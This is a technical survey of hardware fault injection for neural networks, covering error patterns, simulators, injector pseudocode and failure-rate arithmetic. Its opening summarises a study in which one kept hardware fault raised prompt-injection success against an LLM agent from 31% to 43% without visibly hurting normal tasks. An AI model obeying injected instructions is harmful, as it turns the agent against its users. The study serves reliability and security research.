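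In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) studied persistent faults in agents, systems in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions and responds to the results. In each faulty run, they flipped two random bits in one weight, an error that SEC-DED could not correct, and left them flipped until the run ended. The study therefore covers persistent faults in a minimal cluster of two bits, but not errors that span several weights or follow a hardware pattern. It also has no single-flip runs for comparison.

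The study covers 6,814 runs, including more than 4,300 with faults. Some agents noticed that an action had failed and tried again. In a test of tool use, agents still completed the task after 3.3% to 25.9% of malformed tool calls, depending on the model. They never recovered when the model repeated one token until it reached its length limit. This repetition also accounted for nearly all of a 38% increase in generated text.

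For the main model, Qwen3.6-27B, this repetition occurred in 11.3% of faulty runs. If the weights were in BF16, two random flips would include the top exponent bit 12.5% of the time, so that bit may explain most of these failures. The other two models had much lower rates, 1.3% and 4.8%, so the same flip evidently isn't always this harmful.

One fault also had a much larger effect than the average. Across random faults, the success rate of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions to take control of an agent, changed by less than two percentage points. Rubey and colleagues then chose one fault that had caused an injection to succeed and kept it in place for the whole test. Attack success rose from 31% to 43%, while the share of normal tasks the agent completed went from 56% to 58%. They selected this fault because it was harmful, so it isn't typical. But a user whose requests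 always went to that faulty copy of the model would face the higher risk every time, and couldn't detect the problem from the agent's performance on ordinary tasks.

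## Building and checking a structured fault injector

Cross-layer fault injection combines detailed hardware simulation with fast software injection. The simulation runs a small part of the network to find which wrong values each fault produces, and the software injector then reproduces those values in the complete network. Simulating the whole chip would be too slow for a large network, and flipping random bits in software would not account for the hardware.

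### Six steps and what each one loses

| Step | What the researcher does | What the step loses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose the faults | Lists physical faults and estimates how often each occurs | Faults outside the list |
| 2. Simulate the hardware | Injects each fault into a gate-level or RTL model | Heat, voltage and circuits outside the model |
| 3. Record error signatures | Notes which values, bits and positions differ from a fault-free run | The error's route and its dependence on the input |
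| 4. Fit a distribution | Counts how often each pattern occurs | Rare patterns, and links between features fitted separately |
| 5. Replay in software | Applies the patterns to a full network | Most crashes, hangs and delays |
| 6. Validate | Compares the results with a lower-level simulation or a beam test | Any fault that the reference test also leaves out |

The available software often limits which faults can be modelled in the first step. Tung and colleagues used stuck-at faults because commercial simulators generally don't support more accurate models, such as short circuits between wires. They argue that most other local defects would produce similar error patterns, since the errors reach the output along the same paths. They accept that some defects could spread errors more widely.

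The fourth step can create errors that no real fault would cause. Suppose half of all faults make one value far too large, and the other half set a row of 32 values to zero. If a researcher fits the number of wrong values and the type of error separately, a quarter of the simulated faults will make a row of 32 values far too large. Replaying complete recorded patterns avoids this.

Tung and colleagues propose a software template that reduces the problem by using separate statistics for each operation, number format and faulty circuit. It treats the output as a long list of values, divided into chunks that match the repeating error positions in a warp. Within each chunk, it draws a type of corruption (zero, NaN, infinity or another wrong number) and, for the last type, the bits to flip. Averaging over all the faults in a circuit can still mix patterns that never occur together, so the template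 can also use statistics from a single fault. The researchers did not test it on a neural network.

### Recording patterns from a GPU

In *Fast and Accurate Error Simulation for CNNs against Soft Errors* (2022), Bolchini, Cassano and colleagues built CLASSES, a cross-layer framework, and applied it to the object detector YOLOv3. They studied one operator at a time, such as a convolution or an addition. In 360,000 GPU runs, they flipped single bits in the registers and memory that one thread used, and collected about 137,000 corrupted outputs.

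A convolution's output is a stack of two-dimensional grids called feature maps. The table shows how often each error shape occurred in three convolutions and two other operators.

| Shape | Wrong values | Convolutions | Batch normalization | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single point | One | 41–51% | 77.8% | 90.3% |
| Same row | Several in one row of one map | 12–19% | 2.5% | 1.8% |
| Bullet wake | The same position in several maps | 21–33% | 12.7% | 0% |
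| Shattered glass | A bullet wake that also spreads along a row | 12–16% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Irregular | No clear pattern | 0.2–1.8% | 4.1% | 7.9% |

A single flipped bit corrupted several values in about half of the faulty convolution outputs. Wide corruption patterns were common only in convolutions because threads share data during a convolution but not during an addition.

The software simulator reproduces the four regular shapes and leaves out the irregular ones, which averaged 6.35% of errors. The omission matters little for convolutions, but for addition, irregular patterns made up about four fifths of the errors that affected more than one value.

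In 98.72% of cases, the simulator matched SASSIFI, the GPU injector that supplied the patterns, on whether YOLOv3 still detected the same objects. But Bolchini and colleagues used the same list of faults to derive the patterns and to check them, so the result doesn't show how well the patterns would transfer to new faults. High agreement is also easy to reach if most errors leave the detected objects unchanged. The reference runs flipped bits in registers and memory, so they don't test whether the simulator reproduces a fault in a warp scheduler.

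CLASSES needed 15 hours, compared with 92 hours for a hybrid that ran only the faulty operator in SASSIFI. Much of this sixfold speedup comes from simulating only faults that corrupt an output, which made up 38% of the original injections. On two small image classifiers, CLASSES was 44 and 63 times as fast as TensorFI, an injector that runs its modified operators without GPU acceleration.

### Deriving patterns from the design

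A designer can also work out error patterns before any RTL exists. *FIdelity* (He, Balaprakash and Li, 2020) models brief faults in flip-flops, the circuits that hold bits between clock cycles. It traces how many outputs use each flip-flop's value before the hardware replaces it, and calls the maximum the reuse factor. The table gives its results for convolutions on NVDLA, NVIDIA's open-source accelerator.

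| Faulty flip-flop | Share of all flip-flops | Wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Input or weight, before the on-chip buffer | 7.3% | Every output that uses the value |
| Input, after the buffer | 16.2% | The same position in 16 consecutive channels |
| Weight, after the buffer | 21.6% | Up to 16 neighbours in one row |
| Partial sum or output | 37.9% | One |
| Local control | 5.7% | One, with a random value |
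| Global control | 11.3% | The model assumes that the whole run fails |

He et al. checked these rules with 60,000 RTL injections, about 10,000 of which had a visible effect. In all 8,262 data-path cases, the software model correctly predicted which outputs would be wrong and what their values would be. In the 138 local-control cases, it identified the faulty output but not its value. About 9.5% of the global-control faults were harmless, so assuming that all of them cause failures is slightly pessimistic.

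This check is stricter than comparing final decisions, because different errors can lead to the same decision. But it covers only one accelerator and single-cycle faults. The method was more than 10,000 times as fast as full RTL simulation.

### Simulating the systolic array

A third approach is to keep a simplified model of the hardware and run it during each test. *SAFFIRA*, which Taheri, Daneshtalab and colleagues (2024), in *SAFFIRA*, introduced for systolic arrays, represents a matrix multiplication with three equations:

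$$x_{ij}^{(k)}=x_{i,j-1}^{(k)},\qquad w_{ij}^{(k)}=w_{i-1,j}^{(k)},$$
$$s_{ij}^{(k)}=s_{ij}^{(k-1)}+x_{ij}^{(k)}\,w_{ij}^{(k)}.$$

Here $x$ is the input, $w$ the weight and $s$ the partial sum at step $k$. In an output-stationary array, the element in row $i$ and column $j$ performs step $k$ in cycle $i+j+k$. To simulate a stuck input register, the researcher changes $x$ at that element at every step. The first equation then carries each wrong input to the next element in the row one cycle later, so the software reproduces how the error spreads without simulating individual gates.

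*SAFFIRA* (Pappalardo, Bellarmino and colleagues, 2025), an extended version of the study, reports 16.3 simulations per second, compared with 5.8 for an earlier hybrid tool and 0.007 for RTL. It also reports 500 inferences in about ten minutes, or only 0.8 per second, so the speedups depend on what counts as one simulation. *ENFOR-SA* (Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) points out that SAFFIRA misses effects that appear only in RTL, such as those of faults in control signals and interconnects.

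Tonetto and colleagues' tool uses RTL simulation only for the part of the calculation that contains the fault, and PyTorch runs the rest of the network. At the chosen layer, PyTorch sends one tile of inputs and weights to an RTL model of the array, which flips a bit and returns the result. In tests with about 42 million injections on ten image classifiers, injection was on average only 6% slower than with a software-only method. It was 569 times as fast as simulating the complete chip. The RTL model contains only the array, so the tool can't represent faults in the memory system or the processor that controls the array.

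### Which tools accept new patterns

*MRFI* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes an open-source PyTorch injector with two replaceable parts, a selector that chooses which values to corrupt and an error model that changes them. Users can write either part as a Python function, so they could load patterns recorded from another simulation. The tool has no hardware model of its own. Its results followed the same trends as those of a more detailed accelerator simulator, but that comparison used bit flips, so it doesn't validate any clustered pattern.

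| Tool or template | Where the error structure comes from | What the user can supply |
|---|---|---|
| CLASSES | Recorded GPU errors | New patterns, with code to reproduce them |
| FIdelity | Reuse of stored values | A description of the accelerator |
| SAFFIRA | Equations for the array | Fault locations, either transient or permanent |
| ENFOR-SA | RTL of the array | The array design and the network |
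| MRFI | The user's functions | Any positions and wrong values |
| Tung and colleagues' template | Gate-level statistics | Error distributions for each circuit |

New tools still often model faults as accumulated bit flips. *SPINE* (2026), for example, adds bit flips to one layer of a quantized network until the network's prediction changes. This measures how much damage each layer can tolerate, but because the other layers stay intact, it doesn't cover a fault in a circuit that all the layers share.

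### A short injector

The following pseudocode injects one fault event per trial. It represents the fault's shape, its position in memory or logic, and its duration separately, so a researcher can change one without changing the others.

```text
event    = draw a fault type with probability q[event]
place    = draw a location where this fault can occur
shape    = draw a complete error pattern recorded for this event
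mapping  = find which tensor values and bits use this location
start    = draw a start time
duration = draw a duration for this event

each time the network uses a tensor T:
    X = copy of the correct T
    if start <= current time < start + duration:
        for each (offset, change) in shape:
            target = mapping(T, place, offset)
            if target exists:
                apply change to X[target]
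    X = apply ECC or other protection to X
    continue the calculation with X

record the outcome and the weight r[event] / q[event]
```

An injected fault can flip a bit, fix it at 0 or 1, or replace the whole value. The injector should apply each fault to a copy of the correct tensor, because flipping the same bit twice would repair it. During training, later steps must start from the weights that the faulty run has produced, so the "correct" tensor is only the one that existed just before the current injection. A transient fault in stored data lasts until the next write, whereas a permanent fault lasts for the whole test.

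The protection step must match the hardware, so ECC should apply only to stored words. In the last line, $r$ is the real rate of each event, which is needed for the final calculation.

### A fair comparison with independent flips

A researcher can match the two fault models in two ways, and the choice can reverse the result. Suppose a structured event produces 16 wrong bits on average and makes the network fail 20% of the time, while a single flip makes it fail 2% of the time.

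| What is equal | Structured events | Single flips | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event rate | 100 | 100 | 20 and 2 |
| Bit error rate | 100 | 1,600 | 20 and 32 |

Structured faults cause ten times as many failures as independent bit flips when event rates are equal, but about 40% fewer when bit error rates are equal. The first comparison shows how wrong an estimate is when it replaces each real fault with one flip, while the second isolates the effect of grouping the same number of wrong bits. A study should state which rate it matched and, ideally, report both comparisons.

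The researcher must count wrong bits in the same tensor for both models, before any error correction, because one flip in an input register can corrupt hundreds of output bits. Huang and colleagues recommend drawing the number of faults from a Poisson distribution when rates are low. Rounding the expected number down would give zero faults whenever it was below one.

The rest of the comparison should follow a few rules:

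- Use the same trained weights, inputs, number format, memory layout and protection for both models.
- Inject faults into the same circuits and at comparable times.
- Count crashes, silent errors and critical errors separately.
- Choose the sample size from the number of separate fault patterns, since repeated runs with one pattern are correlated.
- Add a control that keeps the recorded wrong values but scatters them at random.

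The scattered control separates the effect of the errors' arrangement from the effect of their size. If the scattered control does as much damage as the full pattern, the larger errors explain the result and the clustering adds little.

Comparing fault models on the same circuits is equally important. He and colleagues found that single flips in software variables underestimated the failure rate by up to 25 times. But the single-flip model omitted faults in global control, which contributed the largest part of that rate. Much of the difference may therefore come from the missing circuits.

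Tyagi, Gan and colleagues (2022) provide evidence for this explanation in *Thales*. For the image classifier AlexNet, uniform flips predicted an average accuracy drop of 0.7% given that a fault had occurred, while their hardware-based model predicted 11.4%. When they assumed that global control was fault-free, their model predicted slightly higher accuracy than uniform flips did. They explain that flipping a weight in software corrupts every output that uses it, whereas a faulty register may affect only a few outputs before it receives a new value. In these tests, independent flips therefore slightly overestimated the damage from data faults but greatly underestimated the total damage.

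### One chip or a range of plausible chips

A detailed injector may describe one chip well and another badly. Bolchini and colleagues say that a new network may require new injections. Tung and colleagues don't identify the GPU they modelled, and they note that the spacing between errors may depend on the model. Few researchers can repeat such work, because it requires confidential designs. There is a real risk that people will trust precise statistics from the wrong chip more than a simple assumption.

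When details of the hardware are unknown, a researcher can test a range of fault patterns. He et al. suggest estimating an accelerator's unknown features and varying the estimates to obtain bounds. For memory, the tests could include several cluster widths, row and column faults, and different interleaving distances. For an array, they could include both dataflows and stuck bits in different registers.

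If events are rare enough not to overlap, the overall probability of failure per event is $\sum_j w_jc_j$, where $w_j$ is the share of events of type $j$ and $c_j$ is the probability that one of them causes a failure. This probability lies between the smallest and largest $c_j$. Suppose single-bit faults cause failure 1% of the time, row faults 5% and column faults 30%. If their shares are unknown, the overall probability could be anywhere from 1% to 30%. If column faults make up at most 10% of events in field data, the upper limit falls to 7.5%.

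The researcher needs to measure each $c_j$ only once to calculate the result for any mix. These limits are not a confidence interval, and they hold only if the range includes the patterns that the real chip produces, but they may be enough for a design decision. The exact mix doesn't matter if one protection method performs best for every plausible pattern. If the best method changes with the pattern, as it did in Ma and Bloom's comparison with ECC, the designer knows which hardware measurement to obtain next.

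### From a conditional probability to failures per hour

Engineers usually measure a product's failure rate in FIT, the number of failures per billion device-hours. For transient faults,

$$\text{failure rate}=\sum_j r_j\,u_j\,c_j,$$

where $r_j$ is the rate of fault $j$, $u_j$ is the fraction of time when the affected circuit is in use, and $c_j$ is the probability of failure if the fault hits during that time.

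He and colleagues assume a raw rate of 600 FIT per megabyte of flip-flops. For an illustrative accelerator with 200,000 flip-flops, that rate gives 15 faults per billion hours. The table uses NVDLA's mix of circuits, with assumed values for activity and failure probability.

| Circuit | Share of faults | Time in use | Failure probability | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data path | 83.0% | 60% | 3% | 0.22 FIT |
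| Local control | 5.7% | 60% | 3% | 0.02 FIT |
| Global control | 11.3% | 60% | 100% | 1.02 FIT |

The total is 1.26 FIT, or about one failure every nine years across 10,000 accelerators. Leaving out global control would lower the estimate to about a fifth of this. The raw rate comes from tests of 40-nanometre flip-flops, so a different manufacturing process could change every row. In their own study of NVDLA, He and colleagues estimated 9.5 FIT for one object-detection test, far above the 0.2 FIT they allocated to these circuits in a self-driving car.

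Software variables also need weights, because some spend much longer in vulnerable circuits than others. Tyagi and colleagues calculate the chance that a fault hits a particular variable as

$$p=\frac{\text{layer's share of run time}\times\text{share of flip-flops holding this type}}{\text{number of such variables in the layer}}.$$

In YOLOv3, this made a weight in the first convolution about 60 times as likely to receive a fault as one in the twelfth. The researchers checked their probabilities against RTL simulations, including 2.6 billion injections that covered every possible fault in one small layer. For the image classifier ResNet-18, ignoring the hardware's idle time made the predicted accuracy 6.35% too low, while using the measured activity reduced the error to 1.58%.

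Researchers often inject rare faults at a higher rate than they occur, so that they can measure their effects. Suppose row faults are 1% of real events but half of all trials. Each row-fault trial should then have a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and each other trial a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. The weight $r/q$ in the pseudocode makes this correction and also converts the result to a rate.

Failure probabilities must also be corrected for excluded faults. For one test program, Tung and colleagues removed 78.2% of possible fault sites because the program could not exercise them. A failure probability measured on the remaining sites would have to be multiplied by 0.218 before being combined with a fault rate for the whole circuit.

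Injecting many faults in one run can make a single fault seem more harmful than it is. *RTL Fault Injection of a Deployed Graph Neural Network Trigger* (2026) tests a circuit that selects events at the Belle II particle-physics experiment. Injecting one fault per run into each of its 211,245 signals would have taken about 488 days, so the researchers injected a fault every 1,846 nanoseconds instead, or about 135 faults per run. If each fault had an independent 1% chance of causing a failure, 74% of runs would fail, which is 74 times the failure rate for a single fault.

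Permanent faults need a different failure-rate calculation from transient faults because one permanent fault can cause many wrong results. Pappalardo and colleagues list a FIT rate beside their permanent-fault results, although they define the formula for transient faults. Researchers need to know how often permanent faults begin, how long they remain undetected, and how often a faulty device gives a wrong answer.

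For example, suppose 100 permanent faults begin per billion device-hours, and each faulty device stays in use for 1,000 hours. At any time, one device in 10,000 is then faulty. If each faulty device makes ten wrong decisions an hour, the fleet makes a million wrong decisions per billion device-hours. The rate of wrong decisions matters most to users, while the rate of new faults matters most to the engineer who replaces the devices.
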